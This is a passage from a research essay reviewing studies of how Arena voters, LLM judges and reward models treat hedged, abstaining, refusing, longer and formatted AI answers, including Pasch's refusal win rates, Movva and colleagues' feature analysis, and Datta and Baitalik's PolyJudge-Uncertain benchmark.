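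People therefore treated a flat answer as a confident one. This is reasonable if the speaker hedges when unsure, but the models of the time rarely did. Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic between June and November 2023, and found that only about 5% of answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt unless the prompt encouraged one. Answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time and hedged answers 68% of the time, so the wording carried some information, but far less than a reader would assume. These error rates are now out of date, but the finding about how participants read flat answers will probably stay accurate for longer, since it depends on how people interpret speech.

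In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on whether people verify a model's answers, 21 participants checked nothing even though the interface displayed the model's uncertainty. Some said they trusted the AI, and others said the answer looked reliable or complete.

Whether a hedge improves decisions depends on where it appears. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI that sees all the pieces selects and places one. The two can easily misunderstand each other because several pieces may fit a description such as "the pink piece". The researchers showed 210 people in the United Kingdom recorded moves by GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and asked whether they would accept each move or step in, for example by asking the AI to verify it. Each participant saw one of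 five versions. In one, the researchers added hedges only to moves they knew to be wrong, covering about half of the errors. In another, they added the same hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty estimate was high.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43% |
| A precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
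| The description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's estimate | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68% |

The last column is the share of good decisions, calculated from the other two columns and the fact that only about 36% of the moves were right. A good decision means accepting a right move or questioning a wrong one. By this measure, people who saw well-placed hedges did about as well as people who could see the board.

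Acceptance of the wrong moves that received a hedge fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge also fell, from 51% to 37%, so seeing some hedges may have made participants more careful in general. The precise description alone cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, although it did not make the AI sound less sure. Readers who know exactly what a model has done can sometimes find the error without a statement about confidence.

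The model's own estimate was only slightly better than chance at identifying which moves to hedge. Of the 42 moves it picked, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% if the hedges had been placed at random. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the 13 right moves and from 57% to 41% on the 29 wrong ones. The drop on wrong moves was not statistically significant. Poelitz and colleagues did not test the drop on right moves, and 13 moves are few. Still, a drop on right moves makes sense, because people who take hedges seriously will reject good answers along with bad ones if the hedges are placed almost at random.

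No honest model can hedge only when it is wrong, because a calibrated "probably" often accompanies a right answer. People who reject hedged answers will therefore lose many correct ones, while people who check them lose only some time. The puzzle study counted a request for verification as not accepting the move, so the fall in acceptance from 87% to 49% combines rejections with requests to check.

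When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the same puzzle turns with two newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the models asked for clarification on 16.7% and 6.2% of turns, respectively, and hedged on fewer than 1%. If they hedge as rarely in ordinary chats, voters' preferences about hedging will affect few battles.

Practice changes how people read these signals. In a longer version of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues gave 25 new participants 50 questions with feedback after each. The agent expressed certainty only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong. Participants began by relying on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the hedged ones, so they had little to learn. After about 20 rounds they relied on nearly all the confident answers and almost none of the hedged ones, and they averaged 97% correct decisions over the whole game. The agent was more informative than a calibrated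 speaker could be, because its hedges always marked errors.

A few confident errors early on made participants' decisions worse even after the agent's wording had become reliable. When five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong, participants made good decisions in only 86% of the later rounds. Those who instead saw five answers that were unsure but right recovered to 98%. The study had only 25 people in each group and excluded the weakest fifth of players, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

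Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can adapt to overconfidence if it stays constant. Their 200 participants used an AI's stated percentage confidence to judge whether it had answered correctly, again with feedback after each of 50 trials. Participants with an overconfident AI learned to discount the inflated numbers, and their share of correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. Those whose AI's confidence was not shifted up or down finished at 86%. In the trivia game, the agent's wording was misleading at first and reliable later, which may be harder to learn than a steady bias.

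In both experiments, each person used one AI throughout and learned after every answer whether it was right. Arena's voters have neither advantage, so when they vote they are likely to assume, as most participants did at the start of the trivia game, that a model is confident if it expresses no doubt.

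## What vote datasets show about hedges, disclaimers and refusals

Researchers have also looked for the effects of cautious wording in large collections of votes and ratings on unscripted answers, but these analyses often group together hedges, abstentions, refusals and disclaimers of ability such as "I can't browse the web". The evidence is strongest for refusals.

### Refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 Arena battles in which the user sent a single prompt. Pasch hand-labelled 3,500 answers and used them to train a classifier that sorted the rest. The categories included "ethical" refusals, where the model gave safety or morality as its reason, and "technical" refusals, where it said it lacked the ability or had too little context or information.

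| Kind of answer | Win rate in all battles | Win rate against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers won only 36% of the time, presumably because many battles ended in ties. Ethical refusals did better when the prompt was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and engaged with the user's request.

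The technical category is the closest measure of abstention in these figures, but it is a poor one because it groups models that lack the information to answer with models that cannot open a database or need more context from the user. Pasch rightly separated refusals from answers that carry a disclaimer but still attempt the task.

These battles set different models against each other, so a model that refuses often might also lose for other reasons. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev searched two public logs of real conversations for such cases and checked whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply. Thirteen combinations of model and user population had enough data for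 a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 3 percentage points (GPT-4o) and 17 (the original GPT-4 of March 2023). In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

People dislike refusals even when the model is otherwise the same, but this is weak evidence that they dislike honest uncertainty. Someone who votes against a refusal didn't get what they asked for, and may not object to an answer that includes "probably".

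### Features learned from pairs of answers

Pasch and Kireyev decided in advance what to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead used a program to find differences between answers, then checked which ones predicted people's choices. They did this for seven datasets, including two large releases of Arena votes.

The researchers convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild these differences from a short list of recurring components, called features. Each dataset gets 32 features, of which about four are active in any one pair of answers. To label a feature, the researchers use a language model to generate a plain description, such as "uses emojis", from five pairs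 in which the feature is strong. They then use another model to apply that description to 300 new pairs, and keep the feature only if the description matches where it is active.

Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the choice:

$$P(A \text{ is chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $D$ is 1 if answer A shows the feature more and 0 if answer B does, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Including $\ell$ holds length fixed, which matters because refusals are usually short and people tend to prefer longer answers. The reported effect is the average change in A's predicted win rate when $D$ goes from 0 to 1. Arena's style control uses a similar regression.

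Refusing a request has the largest effect in Arena, at −31 percentage points. This is the gap between the two sides' win rates. Because the researchers shuffled the order of the answers, those rates should sit evenly around 50%, with the refusing answer winning about 34.5% of decided battles, not 19%, and its opponent 65.5%. This effect is much milder than Pasch's figures. The regression leaves out ties, and the feature also picks up softer cases. It is active in 16% of pairs, while a language model looking for explicit refusals found them in 8.8%.

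Movva and colleagues also tested how much this one preference affects the ranking. They took the 1,000 battles in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed the votes and recalculated the scores. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, overtaking Gemini 1.5 Pro. A strong voter preference can therefore change scores a great deal when models differ in how often they trigger it, though nobody has run the same test for hedging.

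### The mixed record on hedging

The features closest to hedging point in different directions. The table lists them with two others for comparison.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Stays cautious and noncommittal, with disclaimers, hypotheticals or views attributed to others | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects, where the other answer is direct | −14 |
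| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty and gives no answer | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions, where the other answer is uncertain or neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative language, where the other answer is assertive | +3 |
| Community Alignment | Makes its recommendation depend on the user's circumstances | +1 |
| Arena | Claims it can produce images, where the other answer says it can't | −3 |

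HH-RLHF contains comparisons that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. In PRISM, people from many countries rated answers to prompts, often about their values or a controversial subject. The Reddit data come from upvotes on comments written by people. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. In Community Alignment, people chose among four answers that one model had written to reflect different values.

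The HH-RLHF and Arena features both mix hedging with something else. The HH-RLHF feature covers "Probably 1869", which answers the question, as well as "that depends on many things", which doesn't. The Arena feature includes hypotheticals and disclaimers, which a model may well use to distance itself from a request it treats as risky. Critics would most like to cite the HH-RLHF result, where a contrast of −14 means the uncertain answer wins about 43% of the time. A model that gave such answers on a fifth of its prompts and otherwise equaled its rivals would lose about 10 rating points, as much as the hedging model lost in the toy calculation. With the Arena contrast of −21, it would lose about 15.

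In PKU-SafeRLHF, the measured effect of hedging can depend on whether hedges are grouped with refusals. Tentative language raised a response's win rate by 3 points, but a separate feature, giving a definitive answer when the other response hedged or refused, raised it by 9. The 3-point effect may be noise, since only seven of the dataset's 16 features had statistically significant effects and ten had larger effects than this one. Even so, the penalty for hedging seems to appear mainly when hedges are counted in the same category as non-answers. Zhou and colleagues' count of hedging words, which avoids some of this mixing, showed a smaller penalty.

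In PRISM, people marked down both firm opinions and uncertainty given in place of an answer. Refusing to give any personal opinion on a controversial topic carried a 14-point penalty. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters wanted the model to engage with the question in a balanced way. That is reasonable in a conversation about abortion or religion, but a balanced model can still be poorly calibrated. For example, it can present several views on abortion fairly and be overconfident about the date of a court ruling.

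The disclaimer result goes slightly against the claim that leaderboards select against humility. In Arena, answers that said the model could produce images did 3 points worse than answers that admitted it couldn't, so voters did not reward what was presumably a false claim of ability. They may not have penalised it either, because the difference probably can't be distinguished from zero. Eleven of the 22 Arena features had larger effects, and only seven were significant. This kind of false claim is also unusually easy to catch, since the user asked for a picture and didn't get one.

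The larger problem is that these results come from prompts selected for their ambiguity. Movva and colleagues wanted to study preferences, so they reasonably removed queries with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. The filter is also meant to remove factual questions, such as when the Suez Canal opened. The remaining prompts mostly involve advice, opinion and fiction. A hedge in response to these often means "people differ" or "it depends on you", and no answer key could show whether it was warranted.

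The regression also adjusts only for length, so if weaker models hedged more, hedging would be associated with losing votes even if voters didn't mind it. Movva and colleagues state that the features may not cause the choices they predict.

### Caution markers in PRISM

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyses PRISM in a way that deals with the last of these problems. PRISM participants typically held about six conversations in late 2023. In each one, up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The reanalysis uses 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 people. It compares only answers to the same prompt and adjusts for which of the 21 models wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen.

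One study measured twelve properties of each text and estimated how the rating changed with an increase of one standard deviation in each. Length had the largest effect, with a gain of 5.56 points, followed by similarity to the prompt at 3.69. Lists and headings were associated with a gain of 1.93 points, and refusal or disclaimer language with a 2.14-point decrease. Caution markers made almost no difference (0.05 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to +0.4).

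This result suggests that raters were, on average, indifferent to warnings about harm. It leaves open how they reacted to admissions that the answer might be wrong. Chen and colleagues built their list of caution markers to match a survey question about safety, so it measures safety warnings. The list contains phrases such as "seek professional help", "be careful" and "not a substitute", and words such as "risk", "dangerous" and "hotline", but it does not contain "probably", "I think" or "I'm not sure".

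The refusal measure, by contrast, covers too much. "I cannot provide" may begin a refusal, "as an AI language model" often begins a disclaimer, and "I do not have personal opinions" may be followed by a good summary of other people's opinions, but all three phrases count towards the same score. An outright refusal also probably loses a good deal more than 2.14 points, because most answers presumably contain no such phrases, so one that does can lie several standard deviations above the rest on this measure.

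The penalty was smaller but present in a stricter comparison. In later turns of a conversation, participants rated two answers sampled from the same model, and refusal and disclaimer language still lowered ratings by 0.81 points.

People also seem to differ in how much they mind such language. Chen and colleagues estimated that the penalty varied between participants with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which is larger than the average penalty. If the variation followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of participants would not have marked such language down. A second method that made fewer assumptions could not confirm that the differences were real, so the evidence is only suggestive. If some people object to this language and others don't, the results depend on who votes.

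### Reactions to "I am unable to answer"

Abstention has had the least attention in the vote data, but Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied it in an experiment, reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people in the United States an AI system's responses to 18 questions. The system declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and its answers to the rest were half true and half false. Nahar and colleagues call the replies that declined to answer refusals. In some groups the system said either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information, which makes those replies abstentions in the sense used here. In the other groups it gave no reason, so participants couldn't tell whether it lacked knowledge or permission.

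Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied when the system declined to answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, false answers scored about 3.0 and bare replies of "I'm unable to answer that question" scored about 1.2. Giving a reason for declining raised the score to 1.9 when the system declined only twice, but made no significant difference when it declined four times.

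Nahar and colleagues found that participants preferred false answers to none, but the experiment doesn't show that people knowingly prefer an error to an abstention. The paper stresses that participants recognised false answers as less accurate, yet they rated the accuracy of true answers only 0.8 points higher. The average over both was 3.5 out of 5, which puts false answers at about 3.1. Many participants evidently thought the false answers were at least partly right, so they were satisfied partly because they believed them.

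The study also gave participants little reason to value abstention. The researchers rotated which questions the system declined, so it was no more likely to decline hard questions than easy ones, and about half of the answers it did give were false. Its abstentions didn't reflect uncertainty in any useful way, so participants did not rate its remaining answers as more accurate than those of a system that never declined.

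After all 18 questions, participants rated the system as a whole on competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and similar qualities. The average rating was about the same whether or not the system had declined to answer any questions, though participants with a strong need for definite answers preferred the system that always answered. Abstentions annoyed people when they happened, but most people didn't rate the system lower for them afterwards. Arena would count the annoyance every time but never collect the overall ratings, on which the abstaining system did about as well as the other.

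Giving a reason helps with refusals too, though only somewhat. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment with about 480 people, found that direct refusals got the worst reactions and explained refusals got slightly better ones. Partial compliance, where the model gives general information but leaves out details someone could act on, got reactions closest to those for a full answer. The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, and the user's intent for less than 0.1%. Participants therefore hardly considered whether the circumstances justified the reply. Voters may treat hedges the same way, but that is a guess.

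### The missing test

The vote data show that models lose votes when they refuse. The effect of hedging is less clear, with estimates ranging from clearly negative to slightly positive depending on the dataset and on what else the analysts counted as a hedge. The penalty for refusing doesn't prove that models also lose Arena votes for expressing honest uncertainty, which is a different behaviour.

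None of these analyses recorded how likely the model was to be wrong when it hedged, and more data of the same kind would not fill that gap. A 14-point penalty on uncertain answers would be good if the models were hedging on questions they reliably answer correctly, but bad if they were guessing.

A study that closed this gap would need checkable factual questions of the kind people bring to Arena. To keep difficulty constant, the researchers could put the same questions to a strong model that gets 95% of them right and a weaker one that gets half right. They would prepare two versions of each answer, one flat and one hedged, with the same claims and about the same length, and let voters choose between them without knowing which model wrote the answer. The hedge would be warranted on the weaker model's answers but mostly not on the stronger model's. Two versions of one answer would look odd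 side by side, so the researchers would have to vary the phrasing a little and mix these battles in with ordinary ones.

The main result would be the difference between the hedge's win rates on the weaker and stronger models' answers. If the hedge lost equally often on both, the votes would contain no information about whether it was warranted, whatever the size of the penalty. If it did better on the weaker model's answers, voters would be giving some credit for accurate uncertainty, and the size of the gap would show how much. Under the toy model's values, with 30% of voters able to tell whether an answer is right, the hedge should win 42.5% of the time on the weaker model's answers and 34.4% on the stronger model's. Arena's text ranking uses more than nine million votes, and about 560 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that gap if the votes were independent and there were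 no ties.

The same experiment could include a disclaimer of ability, a safety warning and an abstention as further versions, so that they could finally be compared on one scale. Researchers should also ask voters afterwards whether they checked the answer, to help estimate what share can tell whether it is right.

A cheaper version could use existing votes. Kireyev points out that comparing a model with itself works for any property that varies by chance, including hedging. An analyst could find battles in which the same model answered nearly the same prompt with and without a hedge, and compare how often it won in each case. Votes would be a better measure here than whether the user keeps chatting, because a hedge may prompt the user to ask "are you sure?", which doesn't suggest satisfaction. In one of Kireyev's populations, users seemed more likely to continue even after a refusal, which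 Kireyev attributes to persistent people retrying the request. The analyst would still have to check that the hedged and unhedged replies made the same claim, because a model that is unsure may give a different answer each time, and the voter may be choosing between the answers rather than the wording.

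## Whether side-by-side comparison itself favours the assertive answer

Side-by-side comparison may itself cause part of the bias toward assertive answers that critics blame on voters. Someone who would give an assertive answer and a hedged answer the same mark might still pick the assertive one when asked to choose, because the two differ only in wording. If so, recruiting more careful voters would not remove the bias, but having voters grade each answer on its own might.

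Automated judges, language models that grade or compare answers in place of people, make this easier to test. A researcher can show a judge the same answers alone and in pairs, with no memory of the first showing carried into the second.

### One judge and two formats

Datta and Baitalik (2026) ran this test in a student workshop paper, *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, using a benchmark they call PolyJudge-Uncertain. They started with 320 short factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They put every answer into English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English), with an assertive version and a version that opened with a hedge such as "I think" or "probably" in each language, for a total of 5,120 items. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and it always had the reference answer.

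Hedging made almost no difference when the judge assessed the correctness of one answer at a time. The judge accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik then showed it two answers and asked it to pick the more correct one or call a tie.

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
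| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge could call a tie, and did so in 89% of the pairs where both answers were wrong. When both were right, it almost always picked the assertive one. But an assertive wrong answer beat a correct one in only two of 1,280 pairs, so assertive wording served mainly as a tie-breaker between correct answers.

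Even so, a developer who tuned a model against this judge would have no reason to let the model hedge. If a tie counts as half a win, the hedged answer scores 0.2% when both answers are right and 46.6% when both are wrong, so it loses on average however likely the answer is to be wrong. The informed voters in the toy model rewarded a warning on a wrong answer. When both answers were wrong and GPT-4o-mini did not call a tie, it favoured the one without the warning, perhaps because the instructions asked only about correctness.

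### A penalty that came from bad sentences

Datta and Baitalik's pilot, which used 80 items built from five questions, had suggested that the judge favoured assertive answers even when grading answers alone. It accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers but only 60% (12 out of 20) of the correct hedged ones. When the researchers read the errors, they found that some of the Hindi templates were so unnatural or ambiguous that the judge could plausibly have misread them. They wrote simpler templates, added automatic checks and expanded the benchmark, and the gap disappeared. The judge's preference for assertive answers in pairs was present both before and after these changes.

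Only ten errors remained in the single-answer test, and none had to do with hedging. Seven came from one question, where the benchmark wrongly rejected "Luna" as a name for the Moon.

Other studies of hedging run the same risk, because most of them insert the hedges with a template or a language model. Raters may therefore be penalising clumsy sentences rather than uncertainty.

### How a pair magnifies a slight preference

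The difference between the two formats may not come from side-by-side comparison itself. A yes-or-no verdict cannot record a slight preference, so the judge may have rated the assertive answers a little higher all along and only shown it when it had to choose.

On a finer scale, graders can favour assertive answers even when they score each answer separately. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models filled in score sheets for job-interview answers, giving confident answers an average of 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61. An interviewer may, however, have better reasons to care about confidence than someone checking a fact.

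A win rate also depends on how consistent a preference is, not just how strong it is. Suppose a judge's impression of each pair is a small fixed advantage for the flat answer plus random variation. If the advantage is a tenth of the variation's standard deviation, the flat answer wins 54% of the time. If the standard deviation is a thirtieth as large, the same advantage wins 99.9% of the time. A model's judgments have little reason to vary when it compares two template sentences that differ by one phrase, whereas human voters differ in taste, attention and knowledge. The 1,276 wins therefore don't mean that GPT-4o-mini has a much stronger preference for confidence than people do.

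Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used a seven-point scale instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They recorded which of two answers to an open-ended question a judge favoured, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. Across four judge models from Meta and Alibaba, the rewrite reversed 35.5% of verdicts when the judge compared the answers side by side, but only 9.0% when it scored them separately.

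In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues paired answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well and told the judges to consider only how well each answer followed them. The judges called a tie in 2% to 7% of the pairs, but when they graded the answers separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. Comparing answers side by side seems to push judges to find a difference even when they are allowed to call a tie.

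The 35.5% reversal rate may overstate the effect of assertiveness. Wordier rewrites reversed 35.2% of the paired verdicts and flattering ones 34.9%. These similar results from such different changes suggest that part of the effect came simply from having a newer model rewrite an older model's text. A neutral paraphrase would have tested this.

### What comparison does well

Comparison is popular partly because it has real advantages. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on two sets of answers that people had already judged. One set contained ordinary answers. The other, LLMBar-Adversarial, contained 319 pairs in which one answer looked better but did not do what the user had asked.

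GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human choice on 67% of the ordinary pairs when it compared the answers directly and 62% when it scored each one alone. On the deceptive pairs, it agreed on 68% with direct comparison and 78% with separate scoring. For the larger GPT-4o, agreement on the deceptive pairs was only two points lower with comparison than with separate scoring. Seeing both answers helps a judge when the better answer also looks better, and hurts when the worse answer looks better, as when a confident error appears next to a correct but hedged answer.

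In 64 of the 100 mistaken verdicts on deceptive pairs that Jeong and colleagues examined, the judge's explanation accurately described the weakness of the answer it chose. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge write comments on each answer separately before comparing them. This brought GPT-4o-mini back to 78% on the deceptive pairs but lowered its score on the ordinary ones by three points. *FairJudge* (2026) instead trains a judge on the same answers in both formats and rewards it for consistent verdicts. That should remove contradictions, though a judge could also become consistent by penalising hedges in both formats.

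### Judges that penalise hedges in both formats

An older benchmark, EMBER, found a penalty for hedging both with and without comparison. To build it, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, had GPT-4o add hedges and strengtheners to existing text, using those that Zhou and colleagues had found to be most common in models' answers. People then checked that the results read naturally. In one task, LLM judges marked single answers to trivia questions against a reference. In the other, they chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction, without a reference.

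| Judge | Right answers accepted alone: flat | Hedged | Right answer picked from pair: both flat | Right one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Three of the five judges lost more accuracy when comparing pairs, and the other two lost more on single answers. GPT-4o's 19-point drop on single answers is hard to reconcile with the near-zero effect in PolyJudge-Uncertain. The wording of the hedges may explain some of the difference. One of EMBER's examples begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could easily mistake for an abstention. The drop also depends on which model wrote the answers. It was 19 points for GPT-4's answers, which the table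 covers, but 6.6 points for answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

EMBER can't show whether side-by-side comparison itself favours the assertive answer, because its two tasks also differ in their questions and in whether the judge has a reference answer. But it does suggest how much the reference matters. Without one, GPT-4o picked the wrong answer in about 5% more of the pairs when the right answer was hedged. In PolyJudge-Uncertain, where the judge could look up the answer, it preferred an assertive wrong answer to a hedged correct one in 0.16% of pairs.

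Lee and colleagues also had Llama-3-70B compare answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after they added hedges to its answers, a fall of about 270 points on Arena's scale. However, they added the hedges regardless of how likely GPT-4o was to be wrong, so a careful judge would also have had some reason to mark the hedged answers down.

Newer judge models are less swayed by assertiveness. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test called JudgeBiasBench from pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. They made the preferred answer less assertive and the other more so, then measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. It was 35.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 10.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 5.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models trained specifically as judges did worse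 than the two newer models, at 26% to 68%.

Some of the 5.9% is probably noise, because across all twelve biases in the test, Claude changed 291 verdicts from wrong to right as well as 384 from right to wrong. On the other hand, JudgeBiasBench kept only pairs in which a strong model still agreed with the original human preference after the rewrite, so it contains few close calls. It can't show whether a strong judge would use confidence to break a tie between two equally good answers, as GPT-4o-mini did almost every time.

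### Benchmarks that imitate votes

Developers who don't want to wait for thousands of human votes can use automated benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that most benchmarks with automated judges use pairs, and reliability is a good reason to do so. The study estimates that reliability, meaning how consistently a benchmark tells models apart, has an upper limit of 0.95 to 0.97 for pairs of answers from recent models, compared with 0.60 to 0.80 for answers graded alone.

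A reliable judge can still be inaccurate. A judge that breaks nearly every tie in favour of the assertive answer will very consistently separate two chat models if one hedges more than the other. Correcting for length will not remove the effect of a one-word hedge.

Grading answers one at a time can fail in the opposite way, by not distinguishing between them. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between this format and side-by-side comparison in how well LLM judges agreed with people, partly because many judges gave every answer the same score.

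These results are weak evidence of how people vote on open questions. Datta and Baitalik tested one small model on one-sentence facts with a reference supplied, and they point out that such a task favours answers that resemble the reference. Arena voters have no reference, and the two answers they see usually differ in content as well as tone, so confidence decides fewer exact ties. Such ties will become more common if the leading models increasingly give equally good answers.

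There is little human evidence on side-by-side comparison itself. Lee and colleagues had nine people mark EMBER's trivia answers against the reference, and their accuracy was 87.3% on flat answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This shows that people can ignore a hedge when they have an answer key and need only mark an answer right or wrong, but not which version they would have picked. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by using only some of the information. A voter comparing two long answers may do the same. But the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment gave cautious answers lower marks on a five-point scale, so people can penalise caution without a side-by-side comparison.

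### Reward models

Pairwise comparisons also shape training, because developers usually fit a reward model to them with the same formula that Arena uses to rate chat models. Any trait that regularly decides between otherwise equal answers can therefore raise an answer's score, even when the reward model later scores that answer alone.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added confidence scores to the end of answers and compared identical answers with a high score (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3). Reward models consistently favoured the high score, both on answers that people had preferred and on answers they had rejected.

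Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,\text{high})-R(y_c,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,\text{low})-R(y_r,\text{high})\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $y_c$ the preferred answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. The first term favours high confidence on preferred answers, and the second favours low confidence on rejected ones. On school mathematics problems, a Llama model trained with the corrected rewards had a calibration error 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than one trained the usual way. The method assumes that preferred answers are the better ones. If raters had chosen an answer because it sounded sure, the correction would teach the reward model to favour high confidence on that answer too.

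Hedged wording can also lower the score a reward model gives an answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging the right answer reduced how often it outscored an unhedged wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models showed this bias even though they scored one answer at a time and so made no side-by-side comparison when they judged. In JudgeBiasBench, too, making the worse answer more assertive overturned 6% to 28% of reward models' correct verdicts. None of these studies trained a second reward model on single ratings of the same answers, so they can't show whether the bias came from comparing answers in pairs or from the raters themselves.

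Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over unhedged ones, took the difference, and removed that component before computing the score. The average penalty for hedging almost vanished, and overall accuracy on a standard test stayed at 70.1%. On exam questions, one of the strongest of the five models had favoured the unhedged version of a right answer almost every time, whether or not it could identify the right answer itself. After the correction, it favoured the unhedged version 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% on those it got wrong, so its scores now carried useful information the bias had obscured, with hedges preferred roughly where the model was likely to be mistaken.

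The correction may not last once a developer uses it to train a chat model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that fixing one bias in a reward model redirects optimisation towards others, so a chat model that is no longer rewarded for sounding sure may learn to exaggerate another trait the reward model favours.

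## Why long and formatted answers look better informed

A reader who can't check an answer has to judge the writer's knowledge from the answer itself. People who know a subject well can usually say more about it, supply names and figures, and put them in a sensible order, so a long, well-organised answer looks well informed. Goedecke asked Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India and got two long, detailed answers that broadly agreed but stressed different motives. He couldn't tell which was better, and a voter in that position has little to go on except presentation.

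Length and formatting can make an answer seem confident even if it never says how sure it is. Adding bullet points and putting the key date in bold can make a model sound surer, just as dropping "probably" can. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Three reasons a longer answer might win

In about 50,000 Arena votes that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) analysed in *From Lists to Emojis*, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also describes strong user preferences for length and formatting, and length had the largest effect of the twelve text properties in the PRISM reanalysis. At least three things could produce this pattern:

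- **Completeness:** the longer answer contains more of what the user needs.
- **A misleading cue:** voters take length as a sign of knowledge, and would reward it even if the extra text were empty or wrong.
- **Better models:** stronger models happen to write more, and voters are rewarding their accuracy or reasoning.

All three explanations may be true at once, but they give developers different incentives. If long answers win because they are more complete, adding relevant material makes a model's answers more useful. If they win because better models write them, lengthening answers gains no votes. Developers can gain votes by padding answers only if length is a misleading cue.

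Even when a longer answer really is more complete, it is more likely to contain an error, because each added claim could be wrong. Voters may not notice this. If errors are independent and claims are as accurate as those measured by Arena's automated fact-checking, going from five claims to ten would cut the chance that an answer has no errors from a half to a quarter. The longer answer would also contain twice as many true claims, so which one a user should prefer depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

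### Do stronger models simply write more?

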